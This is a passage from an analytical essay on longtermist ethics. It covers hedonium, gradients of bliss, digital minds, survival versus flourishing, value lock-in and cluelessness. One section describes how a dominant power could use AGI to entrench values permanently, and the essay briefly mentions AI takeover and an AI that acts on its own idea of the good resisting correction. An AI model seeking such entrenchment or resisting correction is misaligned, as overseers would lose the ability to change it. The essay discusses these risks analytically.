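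In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so if pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure should be harder to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to bodily damage, and that artificial minds need not work the same way. Gwern answered that a mind with goals in the outside world, and accurate information about it, can be pleased only by putting the world in order. This is a good point about people with projects, but it doesn't apply to hedonium, which has none.

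A more basic objection is that the greatest pleasure may not be as good as the worst pain is bad. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which we act mainly to satisfy bothersome needs, and no state is better than perfect contentment. If contentment is just the absence of anything bad, hedonium would have no positive value to offset the badness of dolorium.

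Nobody has measured H or D, and the choice of unit may contain a moral judgement. Shulman suggests using the choices that agents make and the amount of neural hardware involved. But someone who would refuse an hour of torture for any amount of bliss could say either that the torture contains more units of feeling or that each of its units matters more. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, accepts that designers could produce beings with more intense pleasures and pains than any human's, but this leaves open how the pleasures and pains compare. Shulman's symmetry is a reasonable starting assumption, but it has not been shown to be true.

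### How unequal experiences are

Hedonium's advantage over other uses of matter depends on how much better the best experiences are than ordinary ones. A human brain uses about 20 watts in most waking states, whether the person is bored or ecstatic, so value per joule varies a great deal even within a single design.

Gómez-Emilsson thinks the range of intensity is enormous. In his appeal for ClusterFree, the campaign he co-founded for people with cluster headaches, he describes the scale of impact as logarithmic and estimates that 70,000 people are in extreme agony at any moment. The appeal was published with *Expression, Support, and Perseverance* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies intensity. If each point on a ten-point pain scale doubled the intensity, a pain of 10 would be 256 times as intense as a pain of 2, instead of five times.

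If the logarithm of intensity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the most intense 1% of moments contain a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of all intensity, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 9% if σ is 1, 37% if σ is 2, and 75% if σ is 3. In the last case, a planner who worked with averages would miss most of what mattered.

We can't determine which σ is right from the available data. For his master's thesis, Gómez-Emilsson analysed mood reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who chose among 176 emotions and rated their intensity from 1 to 5. He found that people who reported feeling "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods for unusually long. Some good moments may therefore have larger effects than others, although the people who report them may be happier to begin with. A five-point scale can't show whether one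 feeling is three times as intense as another or three hundred times.

Brain recordings show large differences too. When 29 people inhaled 12 milligrams of the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, brain activity at 0.5 Hz rose by 415% at its peak. Gómez-Emilsson bets that the strength of the brain's electromagnetic field tracks the intensity of an experience. But intensity is distinct from valence, and a fivefold rise in an electrical signal doesn't make an experience five times as valuable. The evidence makes large inequalities plausible, which gives some support to Moorhouse and MacAskill's premise that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, but it doesn't show how fat the tail is.

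### Gradients of bliss

Pearce wants moods to keep responding to events but always stay above neutral, which he calls hedonic zero. Bad news would still lower someone's mood, but only from superb to very good. In *24 Predictions for the Year 3000*, he imagines a future in which genetic engineering has opened up kinds of consciousness that no human could conceive of, all of them blissful, and experience below hedonic zero has become physically impossible.

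The theory of reinforcement learning offers some support, because an agent's choices usually depend on the differences between its rewards. An agent that chooses among rewards of −5, 0 and 5 will make the same choices if they become 5, 10 and 15. This can fail when the agent controls how long a task lasts. A robot that loses one point per step until it finds the exit will hurry. If every step earns ten more points, the robot gains nine per step and has a reason never to leave. The problem disappears if life after the exit gets the same bonus, as it would in Pearce's world, where everything is enjoyable.

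This shows that behaviour doesn't logically require negative rewards, but it doesn't show that a mind can do without suffering, because nobody knows how numerical reward relates to felt pleasure. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Brian Tomasik says he is still very confused about why animals evolved to feel both. He also thinks our robot descendants are unlikely to be altruistic enough to adopt gradients of bliss, even if the design were possible.

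A strict hedonist would object that Pearce's people experience less pleasure than they could. If their moods vary between 7 and 10 with an average of 8.5, constant bliss at 10 would give them 18% more pleasure. They also need bodies, senses and memories, which use resources that could go to hedonium instead. But they can notice a fire, repair a reactor or change their minds, and a civilisation needs somebody or something that can do these things.

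### A design for a happy mind that still works

Gómez-Emilsson's *Wireheading Done Right* develops Pearce's idea into a rough design. A wirehead is a being that has changed its reward system to be happy all the time. Most people use the word for an addict with an electrode in the brain. Gómez-Emilsson asks whether a wirehead could instead be sane and productive.

The design starts from three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is energetic and comes from exercise, stimulants or anticipation. Slow euphoria is relaxed and comes from a hug or an opioid. Spiritual euphoria comes from how someone sees the big picture, and people seek it through philosophy, religious practice or psychedelics. Gómez-Emilsson derived these categories from his own study of how drugs affect people.

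The main obstacle is that moods return to a set point. A model by Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove, which the essay draws on, treats mood as a random walk with a constant pull towards a personal baseline. In a simplified version, someone who starts at x<sub>0</sub> with baseline μ has an expected mood after time t of

μ + (x<sub>0</sub> − μ)e<sup>−θt</sup>,

where θ is the strength of the pull. If half of any boost fades each week, a boost of four points shrinks to a quarter of a point after four weeks. Lasting happiness therefore requires a higher baseline or a change in how moods lead to one another.

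Gómez-Emilsson describes three ways to get this wrong. The first is to ignore the brain's negative feedback. Each dose of a drug works less well than the last, and withdrawal brings the opposite feeling, so calming drugs leave people anxious and stimulants leave them low.

The second is to remove the feedback and get stuck. Electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres doesn't seem to lose its effect, but mice that can stimulate themselves neglect food and sleep. Some people do much the same, although those who already feel good can usually resist. Euphoria that comes on quickly is especially risky because it reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time, and because it can shrink their sense of self to the present moment, which leaves them little reason to plan for the future.

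The third mistake is to stop caring how anything feels in order to stay competitive, and so become a pure replicator. Gómez-Emilsson worries less about exotic machines than about people who gradually give up everything except income and mental clarity.

His solution is to cycle through three kinds of euphoria. Each kind temporarily weakens the response to itself and makes the next easier to reach. Fast euphoria leads to spiritual, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast. Two fictional wireheads, Link and Leona, complete the cycle once a day. They work with great energy in the morning, explore strange and creative states in the afternoon, and relax completely at night. Moving between the states is rewarding, so neither craves any single one.

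The essay lists seven traits that such a mind would need:

1. It always feels better than neutral.
2. Its picture of its physical and social surroundings is good enough to act on.
3. It can explore any known state of consciousness at will.
4. It can produce information that is useful to others.
5. It is free from unconscious bonds and protected against mind control.
6. It can escape from states that trap it, such as loops of thought.
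7. It can make others happier in ways they didn't know were possible.

The first trait is an ethical requirement, since Gómez-Emilsson thinks designers should guarantee that anyone they create will be glad to be alive. The second is necessary for survival, and the third serves both ethics and survival. The other four would help the mind earn a living in an economy where people trade discoveries about consciousness.

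The cycle is an ingenious answer to craving, but the evidence behind it covers only how moods work now, not the proposed rewiring. One study he cites suggests that a single cycle would not suit everyone. Feeling good goes with high energy in about 30% of people and with low energy in another 30%, while the rest show no correlation. He expects the research to cost billions of dollars and involve hundreds of thousands of people over the coming centuries.

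### Varied civilisations

Many people would rather fill the universe with different societies, full of friendship, art and discovery, than with any single kind of bliss. An objective list view that counts friendship and knowledge as goods supports this preference directly, because hedonium contains neither.

Yudkowsky's essays on "fun theory", written mostly in 2008 and 2009, describe what such a life should contain. He wants people to meet challenges that stretch them, learn things that are really new, rely on their own strength, and see their lives improve over time. He thinks the pleasure of making a scientific discovery can't replace actually making one. A hedonist could reply that challenge and novelty matter to humans because human brains get bored, and that a designer could remove the boredom. Yudkowsky thinks boredom is worth keeping, so the two sides disagree about what is valuable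 rather than how brains work.

MacAskill's saturation view defends variety differently, as good in itself, because more copies of one experience add less and less value. Variety can also help us learn what is good. Suppose two candidates for the best experience each have an independent 50% chance of being worth 100 per unit of resources, and are otherwise worth nothing. Putting 100 units into one candidate has an expected value of 5,000, and so does dividing them equally. On a linear view, uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to diversify. But if using one unit for research showed which candidates were good, there would be a 75% chance of having a good use for the other 99 units, and the expected value would rise to 7,425. A linear hedonist therefore has good reason to support variety during the research, but no reason to keep it afterwards.

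### Minds that benefit more than humans can

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider "super-beneficiaries", artificial minds that are much better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. They resemble the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets so much enjoyment from resources that utilitarians would have to give it all of them.

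Designers could create such a mind in several ways, each suited to a different account of wellbeing. Under hedonism, it could have a wider range of pleasures; under preference satisfactionism, very strong preferences that take few resources to satisfy; and under an objective list view, more knowledge, deeper friendships or greater achievements than any human. Its size might also matter. Super-beneficiaries are the only one of the four answers that designers could adapt to all three accounts.

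Digital minds would also be easy to produce in large numbers, as *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* notes. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that this is a different argument. Many minds can together outweigh humanity even if none of them benefits more than a human does. On the total view, a thousand minds with a wellbeing of 10 each are worth as much as one mind with 10,000. On a critical-level view that subtracts 5 for each mind, the thousand minds are worth 5,000 and the single mind 9,995.

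Running a mind faster doesn't necessarily increase the total experience a star can support. A program that runs a thousand times as fast as a brain could live through a thousand years of experience in one year, but if it also uses a thousand times the power, it needs as much energy for each year of experience as the brain does.

The answer depends on whether digital minds can feel anything, and on how many of them there are. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. They add that even a conscious AI system wouldn't have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of the most advanced systems makes this problem worse. Their paper concerns today's systems, so it doesn't rule out super-beneficiaries on future hardware, but it does raise the problem of what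 would count as one.

### One budget, four uses

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose the total is fixed at 100 units of resources, and each unit yields the amounts below. The numbers are invented, but their order follows from the aim behind each answer.

| Use | Pleasure per unit | Other goods per unit | Satisfied desires per unit | Kinds of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
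| Super-beneficiaries | 30 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Gradients of bliss | 10 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Varied civilisations | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1,000 |

Hedonism and preference satisfactionism each use one column of the table. An objective list view could add pleasure to the other goods, or it could make pleasure worth little without them, for example by multiplying the two totals and taking the square root. A hedonist who values variety might limit each kind of experience to 50 points, as a crude version of saturation.

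| Use | Hedonism | Objective list, added | Objective list, multiplied | Satisfied desires | Hedonism with a limit on each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Super-beneficiaries | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1,732 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Gradients of bliss | 1,000 | 1,600 | 775 | 1,200 | 250 |
| Varied civilisations | 500 | 1,300 | 632 | 600 | 500 |

The objective list view doesn't automatically reject hedonium. Pummer (2017) notes that most people who believe in several basic goods accept that pleasure is one of them. If they simply add the goods up, enough pleasure makes up for the loss of everything else. To avoid this result, they have to say that the goods have value only in combination, or that there is a limit to how much value pleasure alone can contribute.

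Designers could also easily change hedonium's score of zero for satisfied desires. They could give it one very strong desire, to go on feeling exactly as it does, and satisfy that desire without using extra resources. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a rule about which desires count.

Putting a limit on each kind of experience exactly reverses the hedonist's ranking. The limit penalises copies, but engineered bliss could still score highly if it were varied. If designers could make 200 kinds of hedonium, each half as efficient as the original, the total would be 5,000, ten times the score of the varied civilisations. Pearce's future would also score much higher with more than five kinds of experience, and he expects it to have them. On this theory, the ideal universe might be extremely varied yet contain nothing that we would recognise as a society.

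The table is based on the assumption that software can feel. If QRI's physicalism is right and digital minds have almost no experiences, super-beneficiaries would have about zero value under hedonism, while hedonium made from a suitable material would keep its place in the table.

### From a happy mind to the conditions for value

In *Expression, Support, and Perseverance* (November 2026), Gómez-Emilsson says he is now agnostic about whether hedonium is the best use of resources. He gives three roles that something can play in a good future.

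The expression of value happens in experience, the only place where he thinks we know that value occurs. The support of value consists of the other experiences that create the conditions for valuable ones, as when a moment of kindness leads to many happier moments later. The perseverance of value is everything that keeps those conditions stable, including things that feel nothing, such as chairs, computers and sorting algorithms. He thinks it may even include fanaticism, by which he means group loyalty strong enough to change what people perceive as valuable. (This has nothing to do with the philosophers' fanaticism about tiny probabilities.)

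Hedonium might be the best expression of value and still be a poor plan, because a universe of pure bliss has nobody to maintain it. Gómez-Emilsson therefore suspects that the best future may look more like a complex civilisation with a diversity of experiences. This argument against hedonism is weaker than it looks, because a hedonist can keep maintenance as small as possible and turn everything else into hedonium. In the budget above, if maintenance took 20 units of resources, the other 80 would still yield 8,000 points. Maintenance would have to take 95 units for hedonium to score only as well as the varied civilisations.

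His observations about meditators are better evidence for agnosticism. The jhānas are states of deep absorption in Buddhist meditation, and some are intensely pleasant. People who learn to enter them realise that, with enough skill, they could have pleasure all the time, yet they still value other things. Gómez-Emilsson suggests that they may get used to the pleasure, or that the jhānas may reduce craving, including the craving to stay in them. On either explanation, a hedonist could still be right that more jhāna would be better. But if the people who know such pleasure best don't choose to maximise it, that is a difficulty for hedonism.

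The essay also discusses which artificial minds to build. Gómez-Emilsson complains that people condemn training AIs to deny being conscious, building AIs that can't be conscious, caring about AI welfare, and building AIs that are always happy. That leaves only building AIs without checking whether they are conscious or doing well.

He accepts two research programmes instead. One would create conscious AI ethically, with curiosity about value and gradients of wellbeing in place of punishment. The other would create AI that is not conscious and knows this for reasons people can test. On the theory he finds most promising, an experience is a region of an electromagnetic field with its own natural boundary. An algorithm would then involve experience only if changing the shape of the field changed the algorithm's result, and engineers design digital computers to prevent that. He currently prefers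 to keep AI non-conscious for the foreseeable future.

*Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (Hoel, 2026) proposes a version of the second programme that doesn't depend on one theory of consciousness. Hoel wants engineers to give AI so little potential for consciousness that no current or future theory could count it as conscious. This standard is safer than Gómez-Emilsson's, which depends on a field theory that may be wrong, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a machine against theories that don't exist yet. If either version worked, the resulting AI would be a tool for the perseverance of value, and other minds would express that value.

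Gómez-Emilsson's views have changed since QRI's early essays. In 2016 he expected an equation that would calculate valence from quantum fields, and hoped that people who believed we are all one consciousness would eventually bring about a singleton centred on valence. By 2026 he took the symmetry theory "seriously but not religiously". In 2017 he had set consciousness against pure replicators, but by 2026 he thought that systems that feel nothing could be allies of consciousness. Such allies are consistent with the earlier essays, because a useful tool, unlike a pure replicator, doesn't spend everything on copying itself. He had also always wanted minds to explore many states of consciousness.

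The larger change is that he now wants people to start by creating institutions and machines that treat the nature of value as an open problem and make progress on it before anyone makes an irreversible choice. If we spent a thousand years on the problem, we would lose about one five-millionth of the reachable galaxies, by Ord's estimate of how quickly they move out of reach, provided that nobody else settled the matter in the meantime.

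## Choosing between survival and a better course

People alive now can try to make a long future for humanity more likely, or to make that future better. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, developed the idea of a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is at each time. A fairer constitution that endured for a million years would be a trajectory change, unlike a good harvest, whose effects fade. Anyone with limited money and time has to decide how to divide them between survival and a better course.

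### The future as the area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023), provides a way to compare such changes. Let v(t) be the value that humanity produces per year at time t, where t = 0 is the present and τ is the end of humanity. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve,

V = ∫ v(t) dt, taken from 0 to τ, which equals v̄τ,

where v̄ is the average value per year. For a classical utilitarian, v(t) is all the happiness minus all the suffering at that time, and other theories could include art, knowledge or equality. A year counts for the same whenever it occurs. But the framework requires the value of different times to add up, so it doesn't fit the saturation view, on which repeating the same experiences in a later age adds less and less.

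Ord considers four simple changes to the curve. An advancement shifts it earlier, so humanity reaches every later stage d years sooner. A speed-up compresses it, so everything happens γ times as fast. A gain raises it by a constant amount g, and an enhancement multiplies its height by a factor γ.

Suppose humanity lasts a million years and v(t) rises steadily from 1 unit a year now to 19 at the end. The average is 10 units a year, so the future is worth 10 million units.

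| Change | Effect on V | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, fixed end date | (v<sub>τ</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>)d | +18 |
| Advancement of one year, end also comes sooner | −v<sub>0</sub>d | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, fixed end date | (v<sub>τ</sub> − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ | about +90,000 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end also comes sooner | −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ | about −99,000 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | gτ | +10,000 |
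| Enhancement of 1% | (γ − 1)v̄τ | +100,000 |

Whether advancements and speed-ups are good or bad depends on what ends humanity. If an asteroid arrives on a fixed date, an advancement replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final, higher level. If a dangerous invention ends humanity, faster progress also brings the invention forward, and we just lose a year. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that not knowing what will end humanity undermines the case for progress in general. Unless we can learn more, he thinks we should advance some kinds of progress relative to others, for example by developing vaccines before anyone can engineer new viruses.

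A longer future doesn't make an advancement more valuable. If the same rise took ten million years, advancing it by one year would still be worth 18 units, while a 1% enhancement would be worth a million units.

Reducing near-term extinction risk works like an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, which is as good as making every future year 1.25% better. The main advantage of survival work is that extinction is permanent, whereas most improvements would have come eventually. An improvement counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. For example, people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Ord thinks the changes most likely to count as enhancements are saving something irreplaceable and improving a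 society's values shortly before lock-in.

### How much each shortfall costs

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance that we survive this century and F is the expected value of the future if we do. MacAskill illustrates this with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which he says are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.08.

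Eliminating the risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as eliminating the risk.

These two amounts add up to 0.74, but the future is 0.92 short of its maximum. The remaining 0.18 comes only from solving both problems, so progress on either makes the other more important. If F were already 1, for example, removing the 20% risk would add 0.2 instead of 0.02.

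In general, the ratio between the two shortfalls is

[S/(1 − S)] × [(1 − F)/F],

which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F.

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Flourishing shortfall relative to survival shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 20% | 16 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

Someone who thinks good futures are easy to reach would choose a row like the first and prioritise survival. MacAskill and Trammell consider ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable and settle on roughly 100. They assume F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, raising S would do harm.

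The result also depends on how survival is defined. Commenting on Ord's model, MacAskill complained that people easily confuse existential risk with the risk of extinction, although an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. His own definition of survival can cause the same confusion. In the S × F model, humanity fails to survive if something happens this century that essentially guarantees a future whose value is within 0.001 of zero. On a linear view, a happy society that permanently confined itself to the Milky Way would count as failing to survive, because it would have given up nearly all the reachable galaxies.

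MacAskill and Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe may be evidence that the world we saved is badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if we learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and the expected F falls to 1.9%. Survival work would then be worth about a fifth as much as it seemed. The size of the fall depends on how strongly bad government is linked to danger. If the risks were 15% and 25%, the expected F would fall only to 7.75%.

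Another defence of putting survival first is that futures might come in only two kinds, near-best and almost worthless. Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which makes reducing existential risk the overwhelming priority, seems to need an assumption like this. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject it in *Beyond existential risk*. One reason to agree is that many groups may end up sharing the reachable resources, so the share that goes to good uses could be 3%, 30% or 60%. If value is linear in that share, raising it from 30% to 40% would be an enormous gain even though it prevented no catastrophe.

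### Why the larger loss need not come first

The larger of two problems can still be the worse use of effort, so MacAskill and Trammell also consider neglectedness (how little work a problem already gets) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, but 10 to 100 times less tractable.

The argument that survival is less neglected than a better course starts from people's desire to live. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion to them. Governments spend far less than this, but the demand exists and could grow as the dangers become clearer. Very few people feel as strongly about how distant galaxies are used.

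MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against working on flourishing. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but settling who owns other star systems requires laws, often international ones. Some people would also lose from the right decision. If digital minds deserved rights, for example, the companies that owned them would have a reason to resist. MacAskill and Trammell answer that work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to donate or find a job, until years of research and new organisations changed that.

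If neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, as MacAskill and Trammell think, their estimate of scale would make flourishing about 100 times as important as survival. They conclude only that it is at least comparably important. That caution is sensible, because the least favourable figures in their ranges give a ratio of 1.9 × 10 ÷ 100, or about 0.2, and the most favourable give about 98,000. This range supports doing some of each kind of work, but it is too wide to determine how to divide a budget.

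jackva, a participant on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether the comparison has much practical use at all, since few interventions predictably help only one of the two goals. Preventing a nuclear war, for instance, would probably help both. But the goals sometimes conflict. Having a single project build superintelligent AI might make an accident less likely while giving a few people control over everything that follows, and MacAskill thinks such plans look worse once flourishing counts.

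### Whether changes made now could last

The usual objection to work on a better course is that it is pointless because the effects of our actions, apart from extinction, fade over millions of years. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) examines how far the case for focusing on the distant future extends beyond a small set of risks, to projects such as improving values and institutions.

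In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that extinction is less exceptional than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region at around 50%. If the chance of each were 50%, there would be only a 25% chance that our region stayed empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it seems, if the replacements did as well as humans would have done. We can avoid this reduction only by judging that humans would do better than the replacements, and according to the wash-out objection, we can't make that kind of prediction. The same applies to an AI takeover, since the machines would probably build a civilisation too.

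MacAskill then argues that the forces that have kept history changing may come to an end.

| What has caused change | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Indefinite lifespans, or digital copies of a ruler in every important post |
| Children reject their parents' values | Designers choose the values of new minds |
| People change their own minds | Technology that lets believers make their own faith unshakeable |
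| Inventions upset the existing order | Civilisation has discovered almost everything it can |
| Rivals compete and invade | One power dominates, or attacking a star system is much harder than defending it |

*AGI and lock-in* makes the most detailed case for one way this could happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that it could preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and that institutions built from it could pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. They define lock-in by its effect on uncertainty. Before it happens, some feature of the future could turn out in many ways, and afterwards only a few of those ways have any real chance. A dominant power could achieve this in four steps, as MacAskill explains:

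1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. It gives the AGI command of the machines that do the work of the police and army.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads an original copy to check that later versions haven't drifted.

The last step would be like letting the US Supreme Court question James Madison whenever judges disagreed about the Constitution. Copying also makes accidental loss extremely unlikely. If each of ten copies has an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and someone replaces any losses annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. But the risks may not be independent, because an enemy or a flaw in the original design could affect every copy at once.

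Leaders could end up holding power forever without having planned to at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If their risk of losing power is 10% in every period, their chance of lasting 20 periods, or about ten million years, is only 12%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, their chance of lasting forever is 81%. The argument therefore depends on their hold on power becoming steadily more secure, and the technologies in the table are the reason to think it might.

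If star systems are easy to defend, the way they are first divided could last indefinitely, even without a dictator. An auction would favour the rich, and even a fair-minded committee could do lasting damage with a mistaken idea of fairness.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. In 2025 he cited Metaculus forecasts that put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. He adds that rulers have often purged their rivals and suppressed other creeds, so people who could entrench themselves probably would.

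The one-third figure is a personal judgement, and the case for extreme persistence is still largely theoretical. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, called his own earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He could then cite only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objected that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the claim that lock-in could last forever, but a billion years of bad government would still be an immense loss.

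### Not knowing which way an effect points

Knowing that an effect will last doesn't help us choose what to do unless we can tell whether the effect is good or bad. For example, immortal rulers might never abandon their mistakes, or they might live long enough to learn from them. Narrowing the range of possible futures can also be an improvement or a disaster, depending on which futures remain.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) discusses several versions. Simple cluelessness is the least worrying. Helping a stranger across the road may change which children are born centuries later, but we have no reason to expect those changes to be worse rather than better, so they cancel out in expectation. Conscious unawareness means knowing that we haven't thought of some important possibilities. Another problem arises when we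 have serious reasons on both sides and any exact probability seems arbitrary.

Suppose a law on the rights of digital minds would raise F by 0.02 if it worked well and lower it by 0.02 if it went wrong. If every probability of success from 40% to 70% seems equally defensible, the expected effect on F could be anything from −0.004 to +0.008. More arithmetic won't narrow that range, because the disagreement is about which probability to use. MacAskill reports that many people who work on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, have concluded that they are "clueless".

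Cluelessness about long-term effects also applies to survival work, because the value of that work depends on whether the human future is better than whatever would replace it. But cluelessness gives some support to actions that leave important choices open until people know more.

### Keeping options open

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists things that people could do now. MacAskill warns that many of them may turn out to be misguided or even harmful. Four are meant to delay irreversible choices:

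- Prevent AI from making autocracy permanent. Developers could build systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers.
- Postpone large claims on space. A treaty could require international agreement before anyone owned resources beyond the solar system, or limits could take effect once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's.
- Give new laws and institutions an expiry date. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade other countries to join the United States.
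- Slow down the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Countries could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year.

Restraint is fragile if one country can gain by breaking it. If either the United States or China slowed down, the other could race ahead. MacAskill answers that neither government wants an economy that doubles every six months, and that each would probably notice if the other cheated, so cooperation could hold. He also suggests that the leading country could promise to share the benefits, since a guaranteed 80% of a huge prize is better for a nation than an 80% chance of all of it. (Someone who valued the prize strictly linearly would be indifferent between the two, but few governments think that way.) A more awkward problem is that a body strong enough to make everyone wait might also be strong enough to take over. MacAskill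 accepts this risk and prefers arrangements that divide power between several countries or companies.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026, a reader argued that space treaties are hard to obtain and that a country with a decisive advantage could ignore them. Moorhouse agreed that we shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold. He still thought the subject worth studying, because some policies don't depend on treaties and expansion into space could come within decades, but he did not think it should be the next big cause. His concession about treaties greatly weakens the proposal to postpone claims on space.

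Participants in the same thread disagreed about when to pause AI development. One wanted to stop immediately, because time to work on moral questions is scarce and every month of AI progress uses some of it up. Another tentatively replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help with those questions, and preferred an international pause in two years to one now. That argument is persuasive only if a pause will still be possible in two years, which is why the participant who made it supported efforts to bring one closer.

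### Steering

The other actions try to make the course better even if some choices do become permanent:

- Put checks on whoever builds superintelligence. Allied countries could strengthen their bargaining position by producing more of the advanced chips it needs.
- Give AI good values, or a good method of moral inquiry, as well as making it controllable.
- Decide which rights artificial minds should have, including economic and political rights.
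- Find a better way to divide up star systems than letting the first to arrive keep them.
- Improve collective decisions with better voting methods, assemblies of randomly chosen citizens and AI advisers.
- Prevent disasters that would kill billions without ending humanity, since the survivors might be less democratic and less trusting.

All of these except the last require some idea of which direction is better, and a mistake could last as long as a success. For example, an AI that acts on its own idea of the good is harder to correct than one that lets people change it. MacAskill acknowledges this trade-off and suggests aiming for a sound method of moral inquiry, because a slightly faulty method might correct itself, whereas a slightly faulty moral view is more likely to resist correction. He doubts that companies will do this, since they want models whose judgements are predictable and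 uncontroversial.

Putting responsible people in charge could improve many decisions at once, but it conflicts with the aim of spreading power. Suppose a great future requires five right decisions. If five separate groups each make one decision, with an independent 50% chance of getting it right, all five will be right only 3% of the time. A single ruler who has a 40% chance of getting all five right, and otherwise gets all five wrong, is worse on each decision but far more likely to achieve the great future. MacAskill draws this implication from modelling value as a product of factors, then gives reasons to resist it. People who seek power for good ends may not use it as they intended, and they may be poor judges of who is responsible. The example also ignores futures worse than extinction, which a single bad ruler could make much more likely.

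A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper by MacAskill and Assadi, thought that most future value would depend only on whether humanity goes through a comprehensive process of reflection and what share of resources is then used in line with its conclusions. On that view, better voting methods or AI advisers matter mainly because they make such a process more likely.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, another reader objected to aiming for a near-best future. Borrowing Moorhouse and MacAskill's image of sailing for a small island, the reader preferred to improve the ship, so that society moves reliably towards better waters even if it never reaches the island. Much of the list above already fits this approach. The choice between the two aims matters most on linear views, where a society could improve steadily for centuries and still rise only from 0.001 to 0.002.

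Moorhouse doesn't think the work depends on effects that last millions of years. He says the prospect of such effects rarely decides his priorities within Forethought's research, because most of the issues could matter enormously within our lifetimes. That is a good reason to work on them, but not to rank them above survival, since a catastrophe would happen within our lifetimes too.

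## Keeping good values in power under competition

Setting a better course does little good if the people who follow it lose their resources to others. A civilisation that devotes a tenth of its resources to art, rest or bliss has a tenth less for growth, so a rival that puts everything into growth might end up with nearly all the galaxies. This could happen without anyone wanting it, if those who cared least about anything besides growth kept gaining small advantages.

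In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two scenarios in which competition eliminates things we value. In the first, people's minds run as software, and they can buy standard modules for particular mental tasks. Replacing parts of their own minds with better modules makes them more competitive, so they keep doing it until nothing conscious is left. In the second, workers stay conscious but give up whatever doesn't help them compete. Humour, music and play may have evolved partly as ways to advertise one's qualities, and if a test could certify those qualities with less effort, competition would no longer favour displaying them.

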